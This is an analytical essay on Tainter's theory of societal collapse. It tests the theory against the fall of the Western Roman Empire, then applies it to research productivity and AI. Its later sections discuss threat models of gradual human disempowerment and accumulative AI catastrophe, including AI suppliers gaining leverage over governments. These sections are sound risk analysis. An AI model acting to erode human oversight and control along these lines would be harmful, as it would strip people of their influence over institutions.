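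Roman and Palmer (2019), in *The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire*, tried to capture the longer history in a mathematical model. Leaving out the division of 395, which they impose from outside, its main equations are:

Change in army size = 1,142 × (S/0.5 − 1) soldiers a year

Change in territory = 326 × (A/200,000 − 1) + 14,276 × (S/0.5 − 1) km² a year

Change in silver share = 0.002856 × (1 − T/2,500,000) a year

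Roman and Palmer's model tracks the share of silver in the coinage, the number of soldiers and the size of the territory. A high silver share represents profitable conquest, so the army and the territory grow when coins are more than half silver. Once the territory passes 2.5 million km², the silver share falls, and eventually the army and the territory shrink too. The three quantities cycle around an equilibrium without settling there. Roman and Palmer conclude that Marcus Aurelius could have prevented the decline by ending debasement and reducing both the army and the territory, and that these policies could probably have kept the empire going for several more centuries.

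The model makes Tainter's account precise but is not an independent test of it. Its debasement data come from Tainter, and Roman and Palmer derived the main equations from smooth curves they had fitted to the historical record. The first equation also conflicts with Tainter's army figures. In the equation, the army shrinks whenever coins are less than half silver, but in his account the army roughly doubled after the silver coinage had become nearly worthless. The equations also leave out the foreign powers that Marcus Aurelius would have had to face with a smaller army.

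### Why the court lost control

Rome never had a settled rule for choosing an emperor, and a general with a loyal army could always try for the throne. Each new claimant needed a court, officials and troops of his own. Even successful emperors spent heavily on monuments and gifts to show they were legitimate.

Diocletian split the provinces into smaller ones, which left governors with too little power to rebel. He and his successors also separated military from civilian command. These reforms made revolt harder but required many more officials. Taxpayers were therefore paying partly to protect emperors from their own subordinates, and they benefited from that protection only if it meant fewer civil wars. They probably did benefit somewhat, since there were fewer usurpers in the fourth century than in the third.

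In *Corruption and the Decline of Rome* (1988), the historian Ramsay MacMullen argued that officials and officers increasingly used public power for private profit, so that the government's orders and money lost much of their effect before they reached their target. Tainter's evidence includes several such practices. Influential landowners arranged for officials to undervalue their estates, and their neighbours had to make up the lost tax. Others sheltered peasants from the tax collector and made them dependent in return. When the army needed recruits, landowners bribed vagrants to enlist in place of their own labourers.

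The diversion of taxes into private hands can explain how taxpayers could feel crushed while the treasury stayed short of money. The state's losses are hard to estimate because the evidence is mostly complaints and laws against the abuses. A law shows that a practice worried the emperor, but not how common it was or whether it was getting worse.

In the fifth century, the western court also lost control of its commanders. In 454 Valentinian III killed Aetius, his leading general, and two of Aetius's followers killed Valentinian the next year. The West then had nine emperors in 21 years. For much of that time, the general Ricimer decided who held the throne. He had the emperor Majorian killed in 461, a year after Majorian's attempt to retake Africa failed.

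By then the court had few troops who answered only to it. When Attila, the king of the Huns, invaded Gaul in 451, the army that stopped him came largely from Germanic kingdoms inside the empire. Allies like these could fight for the emperor one year and demand land the next, and he had no other force strong enough to resist them. Lost revenue had helped create this dependence, and repeated struggles for the throne then made it much harder for any emperor to keep to a plan for recovery.

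### Was the empire already declining?

Tainter concludes that collapse was "in the end inevitable, as indeed it had always been". This is hard to defend because the western empire lasted for more than four and a half centuries after Augustus stopped expanding it. Archaeologists have also challenged his picture of an exhausted countryside.

Modern ploughs cut deep enough to bring buried Roman pottery to the surface. In an essay for History & Policy (2006), Heather describes how survey teams from the 1970s onward collected every fragment across whole districts, used the density of the finds to locate settlements, and dated many pots to within ten or twenty years. Except in a few areas, such as north-eastern Gaul, they found that there were more rural settlements in the fourth century than at any other time under Roman rule. Heather infers that total farm output was also at its highest then.

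This is strong evidence against the idea that the economy had failed before the invasions. It does not show whether individual farmers were prosperous, since more people might have been sharing the land, and Heather accepts that it does not show how heavily the state taxed them. Tainter cites records in which more than a third of the imperial land in the province around Carthage was deserted in 422. Those records cover only the emperor's estates, so the region as a whole could still have been rich, as von Rummel describes it. Together, the records and the surveys suggest that taxation could have driven some land out of use without causing a general decline in farming.

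Heather also questions the old complaint that the bureaucracy was parasitic. Town councils had once controlled substantial funds, and local landowners competed to sit on them. The central government took the last of this money during the struggle with Persia, and the landowners moved into imperial service, where the rewards now were. Most of the new officials were therefore local gentry who had changed posts. This weakens the claim that administration had become a crushing extra burden, although the towns did lose people who had been willing to run them.

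Heather himself thinks the main cause came from outside the empire. Four centuries of trade, subsidies and war with Rome had made the Germanic peoples richer and better organised, and the Huns then drove several large groups across the frontier within a short time. By 440 these groups had formed two alliances, the Visigoths in southern Gaul and the Vandals in Africa, each combining three groups of more than 10,000 warriors. Heather thinks Rome could have dealt with the groups if they had arrived separately.

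Local landowners then helped the new kingdoms last. They couldn't move their estates, so when the emperor could no longer protect them, many came to terms with the nearest king. This made sense for each landowner, but it took away support the central government needed. The Goths had asked for shelter inside the empire in 376, so they hadn't set out to end it either.

Sabin Roman objects to invasions as an explanation for the collapse, as he does to earthquakes, because Rome had survived them before. Heather answers this well by arguing that the attackers had changed. In the first or second century, a Germanic group could field only a few thousand warriors.

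Heather also accepts that the empire had no spare revenue by 400, which is close to Tainter's point about missing reserves. But Tainter attributes the shortage to the declining returns of empire itself, while Heather attributes it to the cost of matching Persia. The surveys support Heather on the state of the economy, but they cannot show whether an empire of that size would have used up its reserves without a Persian threat. Tainter's claim about reserves therefore holds up better than his claim that the state had already ruined its farmland and population.

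Kyle Harper gives nature a much larger part, arguing in *The Fate of Rome* (2017) that climate change and pandemics brought the empire down. In their three-part review, *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, Haldon, Elton and colleagues agree that historians should take the environment into account but reject much of his case. They argue that he oversimplified the evidence on the plague of the 160s and passed over a major controversy about it. They find "rhetorical flourishes but little evidence" in his account of the sixth-century plague.

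Harper's argument also fits the timing of the West's collapse poorly. The plagues of the second and third centuries came before rural settlement peaked, and the next great plague arrived in 541, after the western empire had fallen. Disease may well have reduced the number of recruits and taxpayers at particular times, but it does not explain why the West failed in the fifth century.

Other historians doubt that "collapse" is the right word. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) treated these centuries as a time of religious and cultural creativity. Walter Goffart called the fall of the West "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand", meaning that Roman policy towards the newcomers had produced, without great violence, kingdoms with many Roman features. This view has some merit, since Germanic kings at first kept much of the Roman administration and the Senate continued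 to meet under Odoacer.

In their published dialogue *The Fall of Rome* (2005), Ward-Perkins and Heather both reject the idea of a peaceful transformation. Heather points out that the emperors fought for about 70 years to keep their land, and that the central government disappeared along with the professional army that taxes had supported. Ward-Perkins also argues that ordinary life became materially poorer. Labyrinth's *Resource Depletion III* lists his three main kinds of evidence as the quality and spread of pottery, the supply of small copper coins, and literacy among the lower classes. These are better measures of everyday life than the survival of the Senate. Brown's evidence about religion and culture is compatible with Ward-Perkins's, because religious life can flourish in a society that loses its government and much of its trade.

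Tainter's view of collapse as a saving also fits the material evidence only in part. He reports that North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals and declined again when the eastern empire reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes. Some taxpayers probably gained from the end of Roman rule, but they also lost the markets and security that their taxes had helped pay for, and in many regions the loss seems to have outweighed the gain.

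### Why the East survived

The eastern government had the same kind of bureaucracy, army and tax system. Some of Tainter's best evidence for the strain they caused comes from the East. The most detailed price records are from Egypt, where farmers also abandoned land. If these institutions were enough to destroy a state, the East should have fallen too.

Tainter argues that the Eastern Empire did not collapse because it was richer, was easier to defend, and had a strong neighbour. He cites an estimate that the western budget was a third of the eastern one, although the West had more than twice as much northern frontier. On those figures, the West had less than a sixth as much money for each mile of that frontier. The East also had to guard its border with Persia, but wars there were infrequent in this period.

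Ward-Perkins puts more weight on geography. Invaders could ravage the Balkans, but a narrow stretch of sea protected the wealthy provinces in Asia Minor and the Near East. He considers this good luck and does not think the East was structurally stronger. The protected provinces kept paying taxes, so the government could replace an army after a defeat. The East also had generals powerful enough to threaten the emperor. Leo I had one of them, Aspar, killed in 471 and kept his throne, whereas the western emperor Valentinian III had killed his general Aetius and died within months.

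Tainter's third reason follows from his rule that collapse requires a power vacuum. If the eastern state had failed, Persia would have taken it over. This predicts what would have replaced the eastern government, but it doesn't explain how that government survived.

Comparing the eastern and western halves of the empire rules out the claim that complexity alone causes collapse. The East had safe, wealthy provinces and could pay its costs, while the similarly complex West, with poorer provinces and a longer frontier, could not. Tainter's theory can accommodate this difference, but whether a state collapses then depends heavily on its geography and neighbours, which a count of officials and soldiers would leave out. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the two halves had similar vulnerabilities but very different exposure.

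In the seventh century, the East faced losses comparable to the West's. It had already lost between a quarter and a third of its people to the plague that began in 541, according to Tainter. A 26-year war with Persia then only recovered lost territory. Arab armies defeated the exhausted empire in 636 and then took Syria, Palestine and Egypt. According to the publisher's summary of *The empire that would not die* (Haldon, 2016), the empire lost three-quarters of its land in total. Tainter said on The Great Simplification that it lost about half its revenue.

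The emperors responded by cutting pay and granting land, which is Tainter's one case of a society surviving through simplification. He believes the land also made soldiers fight better, because they were defending their own farms and families. But simplification nearly ended city life, and he says that only two cities survived.

Historians disagree about whether the eastern emperors gave soldiers land as a deliberate policy or the arrangement grew up gradually. Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2016) notes that only two sparse histories cover the later seventh and early eighth centuries. The surviving laws that protect soldiers' land date from the tenth century. Either way, the eastern state became much simpler while keeping its capital, its emperor and its ability to tax. The western government had lost Africa and most of Gaul and Spain before it could attempt anything similar, and by then it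 depended on soldiers who could take the land for themselves.

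## Whether AI raises or uses up the returns to complexity

The Byzantine emperors survived by devoting fewer resources to complexity. Industrial societies have instead relied mostly on research to find new energy sources and better methods, which keep complexity worthwhile for longer. If research also has declining returns, this approach takes more resources each time a society uses it. AI could reverse that trend, or it could add to the demands that research has to meet.

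### Research productivity before recent AI

In *Complexity and the productivity of innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used American patent records to test whether innovation was likely to stay as productive as it had been, measuring productivity by patents per inventor. Gilbert's *The End of Invention?* describes research by Tainter and colleagues on three million patents. In the mid-1970s, patents commonly came from one person or a small group. Since then, the average team has grown a great deal and patents per inventor have fallen steeply.

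Gold (2021) points out in *The fall of the innovation empire and its possible rise through open science* that Strumsky and her colleagues found the decline in solar and wind power, biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as in old industries. Economists had hoped that new fields, where easy discoveries remain, would make up for exhausted ones.

Patents per inventor is a rough measure because patents vary enormously in value. The ratio also falls if a firm starts naming five inventors on a patent instead of one, even if its research has not changed.

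Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoided patents and measured results. Their paper, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, starts from an identity:

Growth rate = Research productivity × Effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in the American economy as growth in total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital) divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, it rose by a factor of 23 while growth slowed by a factor of less than two. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

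Computer chips show the same pattern. The number of transistors per chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Clancy reviews this evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and finds exceptions. Cotton and wheat yields kept growing steadily over long periods when research effort hardly changed, but research on corn grew at least sixfold without making yields grow any faster.

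Some of that corn research aimed to make the crop more resistant to pests or drought, not to raise yields. Clancy calculates that this could explain the whole decline only if the share of research devoted to yields had fallen by 83 to 95%, which he doubts.

A more serious problem is that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentage gains. Clancy imagines a cook who invents one recipe a year. The cook's collection grows by 10% a year when it holds ten recipes but by only 1% when it holds a hundred, although the cook still invents at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their title could more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

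Whether gains are measured as percentages or absolute amounts matters for Tainter's theory, which is about the benefit from one more unit of spending. For the whole economy, returns decline by either measure. Even if productivity had risen fivefold since the 1930s, the absolute gain per researcher would have fallen by a factor of about eight. But transistor counts on chips have grown more than a millionfold, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than one did in 1971. The chip industry has declining returns only if its customers value the percentage improvement rather than the number of transistors.

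Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual explanation. They matched patents to American firms of every kind and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. The fall that earlier researchers had seen appears among publicly listed firms, which account for a shrinking share of patents.

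They also estimated how a firm's patent output changes with its research spending. In the late 1970s, a 1% increase in spending was associated with 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s with 0.48% more. At those rates, a firm that doubled its spending would have got about 20% more patents in the first period and 39% more in the second. Returns to extra spending diminished in both periods, but less sharply in the later one.

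Gold argued that American patenting surged after 1985 because firms were strategically building large portfolios of dubious patents. Fort and colleagues partly answer this argument by finding that the rise also appears when they count only breakthrough patents or weight patents by citations, and that the link between a firm's patents and its later growth has not weakened. Instead, the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined.

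Together, these studies provide good evidence that steady economic growth has required more and more research. They don't show whether ideas became scarcer or something else, such as regulation or weak competition, held growth back. AI that made ideas easier to produce would help much less if a shortage of ideas was never the obstacle.

### Tainter on postponement

In *The Fundamental Question of Sustainability*, Tainter describes the modern rate of innovation as historically unusual. Most farming societies had little wealth to spare for inventors. He argues that today's system of innovation depends on cheap energy and on steady or rising returns to innovation, and he expects neither to last. He thinks the system will look very different by the end of this century and may not survive in recognizable form.

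His evidence on energy is the ratio of energy obtained to energy used in getting it. For American oil and gas, he gives 100 to 1 in the 1940s, 23 to 1 in the 1970s and 15 to 1 in recent years. The share left over for everything else is one minus the inverse of this ratio, so it has fallen fairly little so far, from 99% to 96% to 93%. Tar sands, at 3 to 2, leave only a third, so the surplus would shrink quickly if the ratio kept falling towards that level.

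A new energy source or a run of inventions can put this off. Taylor and Tainter (2016), in *The Nexus of Population, Energy, Innovation, and Complexity*, ask whether Malthus was wrong to predict crises of food and population or whether the crises "have only been delayed". A society can escape one limit by relying more on another limited resource. They note that producing one calorie of food in rich countries now takes ten calories of fossil fuel.

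Tainter is much more reluctant to say that present societies are close to collapse. *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* mentions interviews from August 2025 and February 2026 in which he seemed unwilling to relate his theory to current events, which apparently frustrated his interviewers. In *Why Complex Societies Collapse*, Donald was surprised to hear him call the present world nothing special. His caution fits his method, since a few bad years cannot confirm a theory drawn from centuries of history.

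He does apply his reasoning to modern innovation, with a qualification. According to Gilbert, he said the system was becoming unproductive or unaffordable "barring unforeseen developments". AI that does research could plausibly be such a development.

### How AI could raise the returns

One explanation for falling research productivity is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. Gold cites the economist Ben Jones, who studied American inventors between 1975 and 1999. Their average age at first invention rose by about eight months a decade, and they became more specialised and worked in larger teams. An AI model can draw on the literature of many fields at once, so it could shorten this preparation or let a small team do the work of a large one.

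AI could also make existing methods affordable. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, and few maintainers of free software could pay for anything similar. If an AI could write such proofs cheaply, these maintainers could protect their software this way too.

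Tainter compares easy discoveries to low-hanging fruit that people have already picked, but how hard a discovery is depends on the tools available. If a better tool makes old, hard problems easy, a field can have easy discoveries again after a long period of declining returns.

Proofs are a favourable case because checking one is much easier than finding it. A computer can confirm a proof in full, so people can use an AI's proof without trusting the AI. Most of the complexity in Tainter's cases involved questions that no program can check, such as whether a new tax will provoke a revolt or whether a frontier needs another legion. AI may still help officials with such questions, but success with proofs would be little evidence that it will.

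### New costs and new problems

AI needs a great deal of equipment and power. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, describe how much organisation a modern chip requires. Digital devices contain up to 50 chemical elements, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. They cite 9% annual growth in the energy use of all digital technology, which doubles consumption in about eight years. They favour shrinking the digital sector, but the physical demands they list do not depend on that position.

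Part of the burden of AI can fall on people who never use it, because data centres compete with them for electricity and chips. New power stations and factories could ease shortages of both, but building them takes resources too.

AI may therefore affect Tainter's two conditions in opposite ways, raising the returns to innovation while making energy and materials scarcer for everyone else.

AI can also change how much work other people have to do. If it finds security flaws in software faster than the maintainers can repair them, a backlog builds up. Finding a flaw helps if the defenders learn of it first, but attackers can use similar tools. Maintainers then have to work faster just to keep their software as safe as it was, much as Rome needed a larger army to hold the same frontier.

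Speeding up one step in securing software may save little labour. Suppose a flaw takes maintainers one hour to find and nine hours to repair. An AI that does all the finding saves them only a tenth of the work, and if it finds ten times as many flaws, their total work rises from 10 hours to 90. AI can also write repairs, so whether it reduces the total labour depends on how much of the repairing and reviewing it can take over.

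### What happens if AI doubles the benefit

The invented society from the discussion of Tainter's curve helps to show how a real improvement can create a new danger. It received benefits of 20√C from spending C on complexity, did best at a spending of 100, and then had a net benefit of 100. Suppose AI doubles the benefit at every level of spending, to 40√C. One more unit of spending now adds about 20/√C, which equals its cost when C is 400:

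Net benefit = 40√400 − 400 = 800 − 400 = 400

The society is four times better off. If AI then fails and spending stays at 400, the benefit returns to the old formula:

Net benefit = 20√400 − 400 = 400 − 400 = 0

Before AI, the society could survive a shock that consumed 80 units, but now it has no reserve for any shock. It is vulnerable because it built an organisation that it can sustain only with AI, even though AI did not make it worse at anything it did before.

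How exposed it is depends on how far it expanded:

| Spending (C) | Net benefit with AI | Net benefit if AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 175 | 75 |
| 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 196 | 364 | 84 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 |

In this example, most of the gain from AI comes without any expansion. At the old spending of 100, AI raises the net benefit from 100 to 300, and quadrupling the spending adds only another 100. A society that stopped at 196 would give up 9% of the best possible net benefit, but it could still absorb the shock of 80 if it lost AI. A society that spent only 25, a quarter of the old amount, would get the same total benefit as before AI, 200.

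A government that cared only about the average result would still choose to spend nearly 400. If AI failed in one year out of ten, the average benefit would be 38√C, and the best level of spending would fall only to 361. At that level, a failure would leave 19 units, far too few to absorb the shock. Competition with rivals would also discourage a society from spending less.

### Which assumptions produce the result

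The exact zero comes from assuming that AI doubles the benefit. If AI raised the benefit by half, the best spending would be 225, and a failure would leave a surplus of 75. If AI tripled it, the best spending would be 900, and a failure would leave a shortfall of 300. A better technology leads the society to expand further and lose more if the technology fails. The same arithmetic applies to electricity or fossil fuel.

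The most important assumption is that spending stays high after the failure. If the society could cut spending back to 100 at once, it would be as well off as before AI. Girard and colleagues call it a ratchet effect when a technology becomes hard to give up once other arrangements rely on it. Their argument makes slow adjustment plausible, but the speed would vary. A company can cancel a software contract in a month, while a health service that has reorganised its hospitals around AI may need years to adjust.

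A second assumption is that AI stops completely and everywhere. If half of its contribution survived, the benefit would be 30√C, and the society at 400 would still have 200 units left. The example also assumes that the old methods work as well as ever, which is optimistic if people have lost the skills to use them.

The arithmetic also leaves out the cost of running AI. If that were a fixed 300 units a year, the society at 400 would have a net benefit of 100, the same as before AI, but it would be much more exposed. Whether the expansion is worthwhile therefore depends partly on the cost of energy and chips.

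Finally, the society has to expand. Tainter (2011) argues in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* that such growth is mostly involuntary, so deciding to conserve resources will not be enough to stop it. If he is right, people will use much of what AI saves to tackle problems they previously lacked the resources for, and the society will move towards 400. Software security would fit this pattern if finding flaws more cheaply led to much more repair work.

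### Telling postponement from escape

Postponement means that AI raises the benefits once, after which extra spending again brings less and less. The example above shows postponement, because 40√C flattens just as 20√C does. Escape would mean that improvements kept arriving fast enough to offset the flattening, without a matching rise in their cost.

Research productivity is the obvious thing to measure, but patents per inventor would be a misleading way to measure it. If AI does the inventing, that ratio could rise sharply even as the total cost of each invention increased. Bloom and colleagues' method is better suited because it starts from all research spending, including spending on computers that replace researchers. A fair version would also include what AI companies spend on developing the models, since the price of using a model may not cover that.

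A few years of remarkable results from AI cannot settle whether it raises the returns to complexity or uses them up, so the measurements would have to run for a long time. Research productivity in the United States rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, as computers and the internet spread, but by the 2000s it had fallen below its 1980s level. Anyone who judged by the 1990s alone would have mistaken a temporary rise for an end to diminishing returns.

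Researchers would also need to track problems until they are resolved. For software, this means measuring the cost per flaw found, repaired and checked, and counting the flaws still waiting. A backlog that grew every year would mean that AI was creating work faster than it removed it. For energy, the test is whether supply, after subtracting the energy used in extraction, grows faster than demand from data centres.

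The best prospect of escaping diminishing returns is that AI improves AI research, so that each model makes the next one cheaper to develop. Evidence from before the recent models was discouraging. Clancy describes a 2020 thesis by Besiroglu, who compared the number of researchers in several branches of machine learning with progress on standard tests. In computer vision, the number of researchers grew about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. Besiroglu counted human researchers, and AI systems now do some of their work. Repeating his comparison today would require adding the cost of computing to the cost of researchers, then checking whether progress per unit of spending keeps rising over several generations of models.

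## How institutions could decay when their work passes to AI

Tainter's curve shows the total benefit a society gets from its complexity, but not who receives it. If AI kept that total rising, a society might escape declining returns and still stop serving most of its members. Some writers on AI call this gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. As in Rome, nobody has to intend the damage, but the outcome could be very different.

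### Why states and markets serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do their work. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and one that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may protect people more than elections do. The protection is easy to overlook because every large society has had it.

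In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national product, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of national product for over a century. Companies make what ordinary people want because they have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, that income would go to the owners of AI systems, and companies would have less reason to cater to everyone else.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could break this pattern by learning the new jobs too. Their whole case depends on this claim, because institutions would still need people if people remained better at a large share of paid work or if customers kept preferring human workers.

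Competition would drive the change. A firm that kept a person involved in every decision could lose business to one that did not, and a trained AI system, unlike a trained worker, can be copied. Students and employers who expected AI to replace a skill might also stop investing in it years before AI was able to.

Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. They now rely on citizens for taxes, for police and soldiers who can refuse an order, and for officials and judges who use discretion in applying the law. AI could supply much of the revenue and do much of this work. It could also draft laws so complex that citizens would need an AI system to understand them.

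This would shift bargaining power. Suppose a state gets 80 of its 100 units of revenue from taxes on people's earnings and 20 from four AI companies of equal size. A tax strike by a tenth of the population would cost it 8 units, and losing one company would cost it 5. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost 2 units and losing one company would cost 20. Officials would then have a reason to listen more to the companies, even if they had nothing against the public.

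The best existing evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. A state that depends less on its taxpayers can therefore keep serving them, at least for some decades. However, oil states still need people to staff their police and ministries, and a state that automated those jobs would depend on its people less than any oil state does.

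### Why other institutions might not correct the drift

If companies stopped serving people, voters might expect the state to step in. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because companies can also influence the state. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profited from AI could likewise spend some of their profits lobbying against rules meant to restrain them.

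A remedy for an economic problem can also create a political one. Suppose a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income. People could buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their work. They would have to rely more on elections to influence it, just as they lost their other means of pressure.

Citizens could own shares in AI companies instead, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership may not preserve power when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. The example is encouraging in one way, because the aristocrats kept their livelihoods.

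Culture is the third domain in the argument. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of what people read, harmful ideas could outlast the communities they damaged.

Correction could fail in these ways, but it might not. Governments have their own reasons to restrain companies that grow too powerful, and rival companies may lobby against each other. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues depends on most of the incentives pushing in the same direction for a long time. They argue convincingly that competition would push companies and governments to use more AI, but less convincingly that each step would also weaken people's ability to reverse it.

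### Collapse, or complexity without people

The Western Roman Empire lost its professional army, its central administration and much of its trade, whereas under gradual disempowerment armies, administrations and trade could all grow. Agencies could handle more cases, laws could become more detailed and supply chains could lengthen while fewer people had any say in them. Tainter's definition of collapse would not cover such a society, because its complexity would be increasing.

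Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo define collapse by whether a society can meet its people's basic needs, so absolute disempowerment would count as a collapse under their definition if it were hard to reverse, but not under Tainter's.

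Past collapses are evidence that institutions can fail without anyone planning it, and that a society can then lose much of its organisation. But every ancient state ran on human labour, so these collapses can't support a forecast that complexity will keep rising while people become powerless.

The historical record may even count against using collapse as a model for this outcome. Kulveit and colleagues observe that past systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on people, though an oppressive state could last for centuries. If the observation is broadly right, the possibility of collapse limited how badly rulers could treat the people who fed them. A state that ran on AI might fail to meet those needs without ever collapsing.

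### What the Roman state depended on

The late Western Roman Empire is still useful for asking who could refuse to cooperate with a government. The right-hand column describes a hypothetical state that has handed most of its work to AI.

| What the government needs | Who could withhold it in the western empire | Who could withhold it in a state run on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Landowners who evaded tax, and invaders who seized provinces | A few AI companies and their owners |
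| Armed force | Commanders and allied Germanic troops | The suppliers of military AI and whoever controls its updates |
| Administration | Local gentry who served as officials | The suppliers of the systems that process cases |

The Roman column omits ordinary farmers, although their taxes paid for nearly everything. A tenant who refused to pay on his own would have been ruined. The farmers' case is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it shows that a state can depend almost entirely on people and still ignore them. To have influence, people also need some way to refuse together. AI would therefore take more influence from citizens who can organise, strike and vote than from those whose rulers already disregard them.

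If a government relied on a few AI suppliers, one of them could ask for favourable laws in return for continued service, much as the general Ricimer could make the western Roman court accept his choice of emperor. The supplier would have less power than Ricimer, who commanded soldiers, because the government could fine it, seize its data centres or buy from a competitor. But the government could switch only if a competitor existed, and seizing data centres would help only if it still employed people who could run them.

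If an AI supplier withdrew its service, went bankrupt or had a long outage, officials might be unable to collect taxes or pay benefits. That would resemble Rome's failure much more closely, because the state would lose capabilities it could not replace. The Roman precedent is therefore a better reason to worry about AI suppliers failing than about AI working well for someone else.

With AI, rulers could also guard against revolt without the extra officials that Diocletian needed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems would not build their own power bases if someone could control them. They also expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it early.

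Luke Kemp, who wrote *Goliath's Curse*, calls a society built on domination a "Goliath". His "Silicon Goliath" is a future in which AI surveillance entrenches rulers' power. The idea fits gradual disempowerment well, since people's inability to resist would keep the regime in place. It is harder to reconcile with Kemp's wider argument that inequality makes societies fragile. Both could be true if surveillance protected rulers from revolt but not from a drought, a war or a fault in the surveillance system.

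### How smaller harms could lead to collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a path to permanent collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system causes sudden ruin, with the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

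Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible. Household devices give criminals a way into private networks, and citizens censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Rival American-led and Chinese-led blocs have split the world economy.

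An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation had already weakened, and people riot. Years of false information make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions no longer match those they were built for. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

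The scenario shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but it isn't evidence that events would unfold this way. Kasirzadeh stipulates the figures for jobs and wealth. A long chain of events also becomes less likely with each added step. If each of six steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen less than 2% of the time. Other sequences could lead to a similar collapse, so the total risk could be higher.

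The scenario's trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, is a poor match for the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could be enough once a society has become fragile, but this attack would be a disaster for a healthy society too. Because the attack is deliberate, the scenario is also partly about misuse. A stronger illustration would start with something societies now survive routinely, such as a regional blackout, and show how earlier harms had made it fatal.

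Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but it is weaker evidence that its effects would be permanent, because most governments kept working and economies recovered.

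Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She proposes distributed monitoring, with separate bodies watching particular sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. That would help with her scenario, where services visibly get worse.

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to see, because services might improve while people lost control of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national product, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These measures are imperfect because laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI, and a manager who always accepts an AI system's recommendation would still be recorded as the decision-maker.

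### The case that institutions can keep up

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the main opposing view. It argues that AI is a tool rather than something like a separate species, and it offers this as a description of present AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. A "normal" technology can still be important, and the paper counts electricity and the internet as examples.

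Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, a prediction that depends on the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. His slides *AI as Normal Technology* separate a model's capabilities from the products companies build with it, and both from the later stages when people adopt those products and adapt their work to them. In an interview that O'Reilly published, he adds that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. A slow pace would give courts, regulators and voters time to notice harm and respond.

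Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" are less opposed on present harms than their titles suggest. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against existing problems such as misinformation and job losses. These problems are among the harms that accumulate in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

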